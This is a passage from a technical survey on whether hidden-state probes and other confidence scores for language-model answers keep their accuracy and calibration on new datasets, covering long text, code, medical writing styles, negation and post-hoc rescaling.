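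Token probabilities did badly in Srey and colleagues' study but beat nearly every other method in ProbeDrift, which computes them differently. ProbeDrift uses the probability of the whole answer, while Srey and colleagues average the probability of the most likely token at each step. For four of the datasets, their prompt also makes the model begin with "Answer:", which it will write with near certainty whether or not the answer is right. Including those tokens probably makes the average less informative. Whatever the reason for the difference, the result that MSP beats probes under shift holds for short free-text answers but may not hold for other formats or other ways of computing the score.

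### From benchmark questions to claims in long text

A harder test is to train a probe on benchmark questions and use it to find false statements in ordinary prose. Labelling prose is expensive, so a probe that passed this test would be useful. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 graded answers pooled from their seven datasets. They then asked three models to write texts on 500 subjects, including people, places, books and inventions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite split the texts into single claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini marked each claim true or false.

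For comparison, other probes were trained on 256 claims from a set of biographies. The table gives average AUROCs over eight other collections of claims, one of which also consists of biographies.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
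| Token entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, untrained, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that probes trained on benchmarks keep a useful signal and are a reasonable starting point when no labelled prose is available. The internal-variance probe does rank claims better than chance without training on labelled prose. But token entropy is one of its three inputs, and entropy alone did as well or slightly better with all three models, so the training may have added nothing to what entropy already provides. Another signal they recommend, the top token probabilities computed at every layer, was no better overall, at 0.69, 0.61 and 0.61.

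The probe on the last hidden state did poorly on new datasets whether it was trained on benchmarks or on biographies. With Qwen, the probe trained on 256 biography claims reached 0.78 on new claims from the same set, but only 0.65 on biographies of other people, even though the prompt was nearly identical. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because GPT-5.4-Mini checked the first set against reference texts but judged the second without them. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the first set and 67% in the second.

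The figures for single subjects are even less reliable. GPT-5.4-Mini marked 95% of Gemma's 637 claims about books as true, so the figure for books depends on how about 30 false claims rank against the rest.

Srey and colleagues also ran one model's text through another model and used the second model's signals instead of the first's. For claims written by Qwen3-8B, the internal-variance probe scored 0.68 with Qwen3-8B's own signals, 0.69 with signals from the smaller Qwen3-4B, and 0.64 with signals from Gemma. Most of the signal that transfers to long text here is therefore also available from other models, as one would expect if much of it reflects how unlikely the text is under any similar model.

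Two papers from 2025 make stronger claims for long text. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, introduced the uncertainty heads that appear in the ProbeDrift table. They designed the heads to score single claims, and the heads beat untrained scores on generated texts about new subjects. The training and test texts had the same general form, so only the subject changed. ProbeDrift trained the heads on 1,800 examples, used them to score whole answers, and tested them on data that differed much more from the training data. The heads' poor results there show that the original finding can't be extended to other tasks, but they don't contradict it.

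In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to recognise false names, dates and similar details. Their training data labelled every one of these details, and they trained a linear probe and also adapted the language model with LoRA. They tested the probes on real data from new datasets and a new task, and reported better results than their baselines. This is one of the more thorough positive results in the survey, though it lacks a comparison with a plain middle-layer probe.

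Stacey and colleagues ran these published probes on ProbeDrift. The probes averaged 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. They scored only 0.37 on TriviaQA, although it was part of their training data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Stacey and colleagues treated each answer as one detail to check, which makes some sense for a two-word answer but very little for a 50-word summary. Measuring how well the probes do their intended job on these datasets would require labels for every detail.

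### Computer code

Code is useful for studying transfer because running a program's tests shows whether it is correct without relying on a grading model. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem. They then showed each model its own programs, asked whether each was correct, and trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer.

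They studied two changes between training and test data. The first was a change of benchmark, in both directions, between LiveCodeBench, which has contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that rely on software libraries. The second was a change of programming language among Python, C++ and Java, with no problem appearing in both training and test. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests. The untrained score is the probability the model gives to "Yes", a form of P(True).

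| Model and test data | Probe trained on the same kind of data | Probe trained on other data | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Coder, new programming language | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss, new programming language | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

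Every probe did worse than one trained on the same kind of data as the test set, but some of the apparent losses came from harder test sets. The Qwen probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.84 there and 0.66 on BigCodeBench. Most of this drop reflects the difficulty of BigCodeBench, because even a probe trained on it reached only 0.69. Comparing a probe's score on its training dataset with its score on a new one therefore makes it easy to confuse a harder test set with poor transfer.

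After a shift, no probe clearly beat the untrained score. The largest lead, 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder on a new programming language, was not statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, the Qwen probe trained on BigCodeBench was 0.12 worse than the model's plain "Yes" probability. ProbeDrift reports a similar pattern, but here the task is of a different kind and the labels come from real tests.

The predictors transferred mostly by recognising problems that the model tends to fail. On a new language, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 when comparing programs written for the same problem. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe scored 0.76 on a new language, against 0.78 for the probe that used the finished program. Such a predictor can help decide which problems need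 testing, but is little use for choosing the best of ten programs for the same problem.

Predicting whether the model's verdict on a program is right was harder. Probes trained for this on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.70 on that dataset for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for gpt-oss, but both fell to 0.48 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing.

One method's score fell less than an ordinary probe's when only the programming language changed. The method searches for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. It tests them by copying the part of one example's hidden state that lies along those directions into another example and checking whether the verdict changes to match. With Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the hidden state's values along these six directions fell from 0.76 to 0.73, while the ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The six-direction probe had no significant advantage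 with gpt-oss, or in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

### From facts to mathematics

Answering mathematics questions depends less on stored facts than answering trivia does, so moving a probe between the two tests whether it has learned something general about being right. Hidden states contain information about success in mathematics. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each question and trained linear probes to predict, before the model had written anything, the share that would be right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probe's mean squared error was 0.037 with Olmo-3-7B and 0.047 with Qwen3-8B. The best alternatives, the model's stated confidence or P(True) after adjustment on graded answers, had errors of 0.050 and 0.074. With gpt-oss-20b, the stated confidence was slightly better than the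 probe.

These results come from probes trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, so they don't show that a probe trained on facts would find the same information. Most evidence on that is discouraging. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, trained on trivia, worked on other factual datasets but did poorly on questions that need mathematical reasoning. Lu's correctness directions also failed to transfer between facts and mathematics. However, Obeso and colleagues report that their probes detect wrong answers in mathematics after training only on labels for factual details. Their probes are applied as the model writes its answer, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes use only the question, and some signs of error may appear only as the model works through a problem.

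### Larger models

The broadest comparisons cover only small models. The largest model in ProbeDrift has 9 billion parameters, because Stacey and colleagues lacked the computing power for more, and the largest in Srey and colleagues' study has 12 billion. Campos and colleagues' models have 20 and 30 billion parameters, but both use only about 3 to 4 billion per token, so these models differ from the others in more than size.

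A few separate results cover models above that size. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model in their P(IK) experiments, which went up to 52 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included models of up to 70 billion, as did Obeso and colleagues. In Seo and colleagues' test on new ParaRel domains, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA lost about as much performance as the one on the 8-billion-parameter version.

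Only the developer can train probes on the hidden states of a model whose weights are private. Google researchers did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) and also had trouble with distribution shift, but their probes detect misuse rather than wrong answers.

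## Which difference between datasets does the damage?

Moving a probe to another dataset changes many things at once. Going from TriviaQA to a multiple-choice exam changes the subjects, wording, answer format and difficulty. It also changes the source of the wrong answers, from the model itself to the exam writer. Any of these changes could make the probe fail, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that it relied on topic. The probe may have learned a real sign of correctness that works only for short answers, or for one style of writing.

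### Changing one thing at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its right answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinician's shorthand notes and casual internet language. For example, a textbook question about the most frequent cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinician's shorthand. This produced 4,000 items, with the medical content of each pair kept the same across the four styles.

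Mishra and colleagues gave four language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters each item with a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question predicted whether the answer was correct. Trained on 400 facts in textbook style, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the other 100. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when they changed one thing.

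| What changed | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Collection of questions, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Collection of questions, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

MMLU-medical contains questions from five medical subjects in MMLU, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Both have four options per question, like MedQA.

### New specialties and the topic shortcut

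For the specialty test, Mishra and colleagues used the 351 facts labeled with one of 15 specialties. For each of five random splits, they trained new probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.06, so the average of 0.03 is imprecise but clearly small.

The test shows that a direction separating right from wrong answers in some specialties also separates them in others. It can't show that probes depend little on topic, because every fact appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. As in Azaria and Mitchell's tables, topic therefore doesn't predict correctness in the training data. Training doesn't favor a probe that uses topic, so there is no topic shortcut to fail when the specialties change.

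A model's own answers don't have this balance, so a predictor trained on them can use the shortcut. Seo and colleagues trained their probe on such answers, and it lost 0.19 on ParaRel's new domains. The gap between 0.19 and 0.03 is in the direction we would expect if the shortcut mattered, but the models and questions differ too much for it to measure the shortcut's effect. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether an exam writer's wrong answers resemble a model's own mistakes.

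The probe lost little on unseen specialties, but its AUROC, averaged over models and styles, ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology. Mishra and colleagues suggest that vocabulary is the reason. Nephrology has distinctive terms such as creatinine and GFR (a measure of kidney function), while rheumatology shares symptoms such as fatigue and weakness with other specialties. They offer a similar explanation for why the probe did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style.

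Nobody has tested this explanation. The distinctive words occur in the question whether the answer that follows is right or wrong, so they could help the predictor only by putting the hidden states in a region where right and wrong answers are easier to separate. That is possible, but chance could account for part of both results, because there are about 23 facts per specialty on average and only 38 of the 500 facts concern rare diseases.

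### How much of the loss from a new style is a failure to transfer?

A probe can score lower on clinical notes for two reasons. The direction it learned from textbook prose may not fit the notes, or the language model may represent correctness less clearly when it reads notes, in which case any probe would do worse. Training a second probe on the notes themselves separates the two. Mishra and colleagues did this for every style, using the same 100 test facts. They also measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

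perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

| Test style | Perplexity | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on the test style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Casual | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
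| Clinical notes | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

Averaged over the three new styles, the textbook probe scores 0.685 and the probes trained on those styles score 0.735. So about half of the textbook probe's loss of 0.095 is a failure to transfer, and the other half remains even when a probe is trained on the style it is tested on. All of the loss on patients' language is a failure to transfer, but most of the loss on clinical notes remains after training on them, perhaps because the notes contain so few words.

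The comparison between style and collection also depends on which layer the probe reads. For each style, Mishra and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the test items, which a user without graded answers couldn't do. For MMLU-medical and MedMCQA, they kept the layer that had worked best on textbook items. Using that layer for the styles too increases the average loss from 0.095 to 0.160. A new writing style then does more damage than a move to MMLU-medical and almost as much as a move to MedMCQA.

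Because Claude wrote all four styles, the probe might have adapted to Claude's way of writing. A repeat with items written by Gemini 3 Flash gave a similar loss, 0.079. Mishra and colleagues also tried 84 questions that members of the public posted on Reddit, paired with right and wrong claims based on a clinician's reply. The textbook probe reached 0.70 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 with Llama-3-8B, close to its scores on Claude's imitation of patients, but only 0.61 and 0.54 with the two smaller Gemma models.

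### What went wrong on MedMCQA?

Mishra and colleagues looked for the cause of the largest loss by elimination. MedMCQA's questions are terse, so they had Claude rewrite 100 of them as patient stories like those in MedQA, keeping the answers unchanged. This raised the average length from 14 words to 58. The probe scored 0.559 on the rewritten questions and 0.561 on the originals, so the question format doesn't explain the loss. They estimate that style and specialty together account for a loss of at most 0.15, which is too little to explain it. They conclude that the remaining cause is most plausibly how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, although they didn't measure how misleading those answers are.

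Another of their results suggests a different cause. When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers for the same 100 items, AUROC rose to 0.727. The wrong answers were still MedMCQA's, but reworded. If the probe had failed because those answers were especially misleading, it should have kept failing, unless the rewriting also made the wrong answers easier to spot.

Claude had rewritten the probe's training answers in the same way, and it tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones. Using word count alone to tell right answers from wrong ones gives an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA items, but only 0.52 on MedMCQA's original answers. A probe could learn to use length, or some other by-product of the rewriting, and would lose that advantage on answers that Claude had not rewritten.

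To check that their probe wasn't just measuring length, Mishra and colleagues trained and tested a probe on MedQA's original answers, where word count doesn't help predict correctness. It scored 0.653, which is well above chance, so there is a signal besides length, but 0.12 below the score on rewritten answers. They argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built the inputs for every condition the same way. Their argument holds for the comparisons between styles and between specialties, where Claude wrote everything, but not for those that use MedMCQA's original answers.

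The main probe scored about 0.65 on MMLU-medical, so moving to that collection seems to cause no loss compared with the score of 0.653 on original MedQA answers. By the same comparison, the loss on MedMCQA shrinks from 0.21 to about 0.09. The comparison is rough, because Mishra and colleagues trained the probe they applied to the other collections on rewritten answers. Still, much of the apparent loss from moving to a new collection may come from losing a cue that the researchers' own procedure had introduced.

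Some of the remaining 0.09 may reflect the difficulty of the questions. Mishra and colleagues don't report how well a probe does when they train and test it on MedMCQA's original answers, so it is unclear how high any probe could score there. A probe they trained on those answers scored 0.670 on MMLU-medical, as good as the MedQA probe when both use the best layer for that test. MedMCQA must contain a signal that also works on other questions, which would fit a dataset where models of this size often don't know the answer.

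### Statements that look unfamiliar

The probes trained on each style did worse on the two styles with the highest perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports the same pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers altered true and false statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating the statements, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so a low score means that the model's hidden states separate true from false less well, not that the training and test data were mismatched.

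With Llama-3.1-8B, three methods, including P(True), had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. All three AUROCs fell as the alterations raised perplexity, and the same happened on MMLU, on the school science questions of OpenBookQA and on TruthfulQA. The researchers summarise each decline as a slope, but they give both −1.76 and −0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, in different comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Larger models were not consistently more robust: among those compared, the decline was steepest for Llama-3.1-70B and almost absent for Gemma-3-4B.

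The decline depended little on whether the model could answer the question. On MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, the probe's AUROC started higher but fell at about the same rate. The decline did vary by subject. True and false answers stayed fairly easy to separate in marketing and sociology, but in high school world history they started out easy to separate and became much harder after small alterations. Topic can therefore affect how a probe does on new data even if the probe hasn't learned each subject's average accuracy.

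Perplexity doesn't explain everything, since translation barely raised it but reduced AUROC more than most other alterations. The medical results also don't quite fit, because patients' language was less predictable than textbook prose and a probe trained on it did just as well. But the increase in perplexity was small there, and a fluent rewording is a milder change than scattered punctuation.

### Negation

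Negating a sentence keeps its topic and most of its wording, but can push a probe's accuracy below chance. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the SAPLMA probe with Meta's LLaMA 30b and, as in the original study, tested it on a topic left out of training. Its accuracy on scientific facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. When they negated facts from the same set (changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

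A probe that ignored the word "not" would get each negated fact wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The actual accuracy lies between that and chance. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the positive versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. However, the negated statements made up only about 3% of this training set, so the probe could do well in training while getting most of them wrong.

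They conclude more broadly that the probe could be detecting any of the many properties that go along with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being asserted in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these would score well on Azaria and Mitchell's tables. Tracking the topic doesn't help on those tables, so the failure on negated facts must have another cause.

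Two later papers disagree about whether probes fail on negated statements because of the probe or the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* attributes the failure to the trained probe rather than the model's representations, because negation did no harm when the probe had trained on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute it to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a successful probe may be only slightly better than guessing.

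Both findings fit a description of the hidden state from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. They propose that truth occupies two directions instead of one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

h = m + t × g + t × p × q,

where m is an average, g is a direction that marks truth in every statement, and q is one that marks truth with the opposite sign when the statement is negated. Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ by 2(g + q), so a simple probe trained on them will score along g + q. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(g − q). The gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is then proportional to

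(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

If q is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. A new probe trained on negated statements would work, because g − q separates the true ones from the false ones. So the information can be present in both kinds of statement, as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* found, even though the direction that reveals it differs between them, as Bao and colleagues argue. In more capable models, g would be long compared with q. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q cancels out and the probe learns g. A classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

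The problem persists in newer models. Mishra and colleagues inspected their probe's most confident errors with Llama-3-8B and found several in which the probe had rejected a correct answer containing a negation. In one case, the correct answer was that the drug bromocriptine was unlikely to be causing a patient's symptoms, and the probe gave it a score of 0.000.

### A signal that changes direction

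The same thing seems to happen between whole datasets. In ProbeDrift, Stacey and colleagues looked for it in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer. They used partial least squares to find the two directions in the hidden states that varied most closely with the grades of the training answers, then plotted the test answers along those directions. When the training and test answers came from the same dataset, better and worse answers formed partly separate clouds. The clouds overlapped more after leave-one-out training, and almost completely after training on summaries.

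Rank correlations between the predicted and actual grades of the test answers quantify the patterns in these pictures. A correlation of 1 means that both sets of grades put the answers in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Test set | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
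| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The first column shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness in all three datasets. The method also found a pattern in the other training sets, and its predictions there correlated with the grades at 0.54 to 0.62. Those figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the answers used for fitting. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information is still present on a new dataset but its relation to the hidden states changes, so directions found on one dataset give reversed or uninformative predictions on another.

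This explains why a probe can fail on data where a newly trained one would work, but not which difference between the datasets is responsible, because ProbeDrift's conditions change several at once. A probe that relied on topic would fail in the same way, since the directions that identify a model's strong subjects in one dataset may be uninformative in the next.

Results on PubMedQA suggest that the form of the answer matters. Llama's hidden states on this dataset fall into two groups. In the smaller group, Llama had answered only "yes" or "no", and in the larger one it had added an explanation. AlignScore gave the bare answers low grades, so a probe trained on PubMedQA can improve its predictions by recognising them, whatever the question is about. Better and worse answers were also partly separate within the larger group, so this can't be the probe's only source of information. But a probe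 trained on news summaries would have had little chance to learn that a one-word answer tends to get a low grade.

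## Do the confidence numbers stay accurate on new data?

A predictor can keep a high AUROC on a new dataset while its probabilities become badly wrong, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues saw something like this in 2022, when they trained P(IK) on TriviaQA and tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, better than the 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194 compared with 0.151. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so zero is perfect and always stating 0.5 gives 0.25. A version trained on arithmetic and three other tasks had a Brier score of 0.042 on arithmetic, so success on these problems wasn't hard to predict.

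### Correcting for a different accuracy

Confidence numbers can become inaccurate on new data because the language model is right more often, or less often, on that data. Yang and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 94% on the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K, 60% on TriviaQA and 3% on SimpleQA.

If only the accuracy changes, there is an exact correction. Let s be the signal a predictor reads, such as a hidden state, and let π be the model's accuracy on the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are

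P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)].

Suppose the last factor is the same on the new data, where the accuracy is π′. Then

new odds = predicted odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

For example, a predictor trained on data where the model was right 70% of the time might give an answer a score of 0.80, which is odds of 4. If the model is right 30% of the time on the new data, the base odds fall from 2.33 to 0.43. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.43 / 2.33 = 0.73, a probability of about 0.42. The correction adds the same constant (here −1.69) to the log-odds of every score, so a linear probe needs only a new value of b. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

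The correction assumes that the proportions of right and wrong answers may change, but that the mix of signals each group produces stays the same. Stacey and colleagues found that the relation between hidden states and correctness changes, which would violate this assumption.

One also needs an estimate of π′. If 30 out of 100 graded answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, and the corrected score in the example anywhere from 0.31 to 0.52. It is possible to estimate π′ without grading anything, from the share q of new answers that score above some cut-off. If a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones exceeded the cut-off on the old data, then

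q = π′ × t + (1 − π′) × f, so π′ = (q − f) / (t − f).

With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and q = 0.38, the estimate is 0.30. This relies on the same assumption and fails if the whole scale of scores has shifted. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports such a case, using a probe that judges whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with the old cut-off and 87% of the time with one chosen using new labels, so the share of scores above the old cut-off could not give a useful estimate.

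### When the correction makes things worse

A predictor that only tracks the topic generally violates the assumption. The model in the earlier example answers 80% of chemistry questions and 30% of history questions correctly, and its predictor outputs 0.8 and 0.3. If 180 of 200 new questions are about history, the model's overall accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.35, but the predictor's numbers are still exactly right. The correction would make them wrong by changing them to 0.64 and 0.16. The assumption fails because the mix of signals among right answers has changed: chemistry questions made up 73% of the right answers before and make up 23% now.

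The accuracy could also fall to 0.35 with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, if the new chemistry questions are so hard that the model gets only 40% of them right. Then 0.8 is far too high for chemistry, while 0.3 is still right for history. The correction lowers both numbers, which reduces the error for chemistry but makes the history number too low.

| What changed | Model accuracy | ECE without correction | ECE with correction |
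|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of topics | 0.35 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Only the difficulty of chemistry | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Both, as the correction assumes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the last row, the model gets 51 of 80 chemistry questions and 19 of 120 history questions right. Chemistry then makes up the same share of the right answers as before, and the same share of the wrong answers. The model's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so a user can't tell from the accuracy whether to apply the correction.

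More flexible rescaling has a limit too, because any function of the score gives the same number to questions with the same score. Suppose the predictor gives 0.8 to both chemistry and biology questions, and the model's accuracy falls to 0.4 in chemistry but stays at 0.8 in biology. With equally many questions from each subject, rescaling the score to 0.6 would reduce the ECE to 0, but 0.6 would be 0.2 too high for chemistry and 0.2 too low for biology.

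### How real predictors have done

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions and mostly underconfident on other tasks. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, its predictions were uniformly low. It had an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the Brier score from always predicting 0.5. Raising all the predictions would have improved the Brier score but not the AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Kadavath and colleagues also trained P(IK) on four tasks, including Lambada, which solved the problem there. On GSM8K, which was not one of the four, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence, although the Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.121.

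A much newer probe, trained only on TriviaQA, did better. In September 2026, Xi and colleagues reported the following results for it on Qwen3-14B.

| Test data | Model accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.27 | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.44 | 0.826 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 0.07 | 0.705 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.864 | 0.398 |

On EntityQuestions, the model's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower than on TriviaQA, yet the probe's numbers stayed accurate without correction. The odds correction would have made them less accurate, turning a score of 0.80 into 0.35. This resembles the case in which only the mix of topics changes, but the numbers would also stay accurate if the probe detects whether the model has recalled a fact and EntityQuestions contains more facts that the model doesn't know. Good calibration after such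 a shift therefore doesn't show whether the probe tracks topics or detects stored knowledge.

On MATH-500, the probe still tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Since 94% of the answers were right, nearly all of the error must be underconfidence, and the probe's average score must have been between 0.55 and 0.66. Here the odds correction would have helped, raising a score of 0.55 to 0.88. The confidence that Qwen stated in words had an ECE of only 0.045 on the same answers, but its AUROC was just 0.638. Its ECE was low mostly because Qwen states high confidence and is nearly always right on this dataset.

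The ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA is also less impressive than it looks, because the model's accuracy there is only 0.066. Stating 0.066 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.062, better than the probe's 0.076. The excellent result on EntityQuestions may be partly luck. Xi and colleagues looked at 40 versions of the probe, with different layers and training settings, that did about equally well on TriviaQA. The worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open. Both are still far below the ECEs of Qwen's stated confidence, 0.529 and 0.436.

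The medical probes that Mishra and colleagues tested on four writing styles were much less well calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.341. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a change in accuracy can't explain this, and the odds correction wouldn't change the scores. Even in the textbook style used for training, the ECE was 0.231. The probes were trained on 800 items, and each hidden state contains between 2,304 and 4,096 numbers. With fewer items than numbers, a linear probe can usually separate the training items perfectly. Training then pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, as far as the penalty on large weights allows, and many scores did end up close to 0 or 1.

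For Llama-3-8B, the confidence cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. A cut-off tuned on one style is clearly unsuitable for another. However, using the best cut-offs instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, even though Mishra and colleagues chose those cut-offs using the test items.

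Several differences could explain why Xi and colleagues' probe kept its calibration on EntityQuestions. They trained it on about 10,000 answers and used separate TriviaQA answers to choose the penalty on large weights, so its scores were well calibrated to begin with. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has reasoned about the question, when the model may already have recalled the fact or failed to, whereas P(IK) uses only the question. The two tasks were also very similar, since both datasets ask for short facts. This probably matters a great deal, because the same probe was badly calibrated on mathematics.

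### Rescaling the scores

Post-hoc calibration leaves the predictor alone and learns a function that maps its scores to better ones. Let z be the log-odds of a score p, that is, log(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling learns one number, T, and Platt scaling learns two, a and c:

temperature scaling: σ(z / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a × z + c).

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. It can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it doesn't help when all the scores are too low. Platt scaling can also shift the scores, and the odds correction is the special case in which a is 1 and c is the log of the ratio of base odds. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function that never decreases, and the graded answers determine the number of steps. None of these methods can fix a poor ranking, as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression adds ties because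 it makes all the scores on one step equal.

More flexible methods need more labels. Mishra and colleagues fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression on about 100 items and tested both methods on another 100. The ECEs below are averages over four models.

| Style | Raw scores | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
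| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

They think isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted such a small sample. It is unclear whether they refitted the methods for each style, so the figures may not show what a user could achieve without labels in the new style. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. On 100 answers with scores spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.10, so part of the remaining 0.135 is probably noise.

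Labels from the old dataset are of limited use for correcting confidence on new data. Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA to rescale the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in words. With isotonic regression, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.013, but the average over their other three factual datasets only fell from 0.542 to 0.274, or to 0.294 with Platt scaling. Fine-tuning the model to state the probe's scores as its own confidence, again using only TriviaQA, helped more than rescaling and lowered the average to 0.113. The same limit appears in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that classify satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images left the ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without it.

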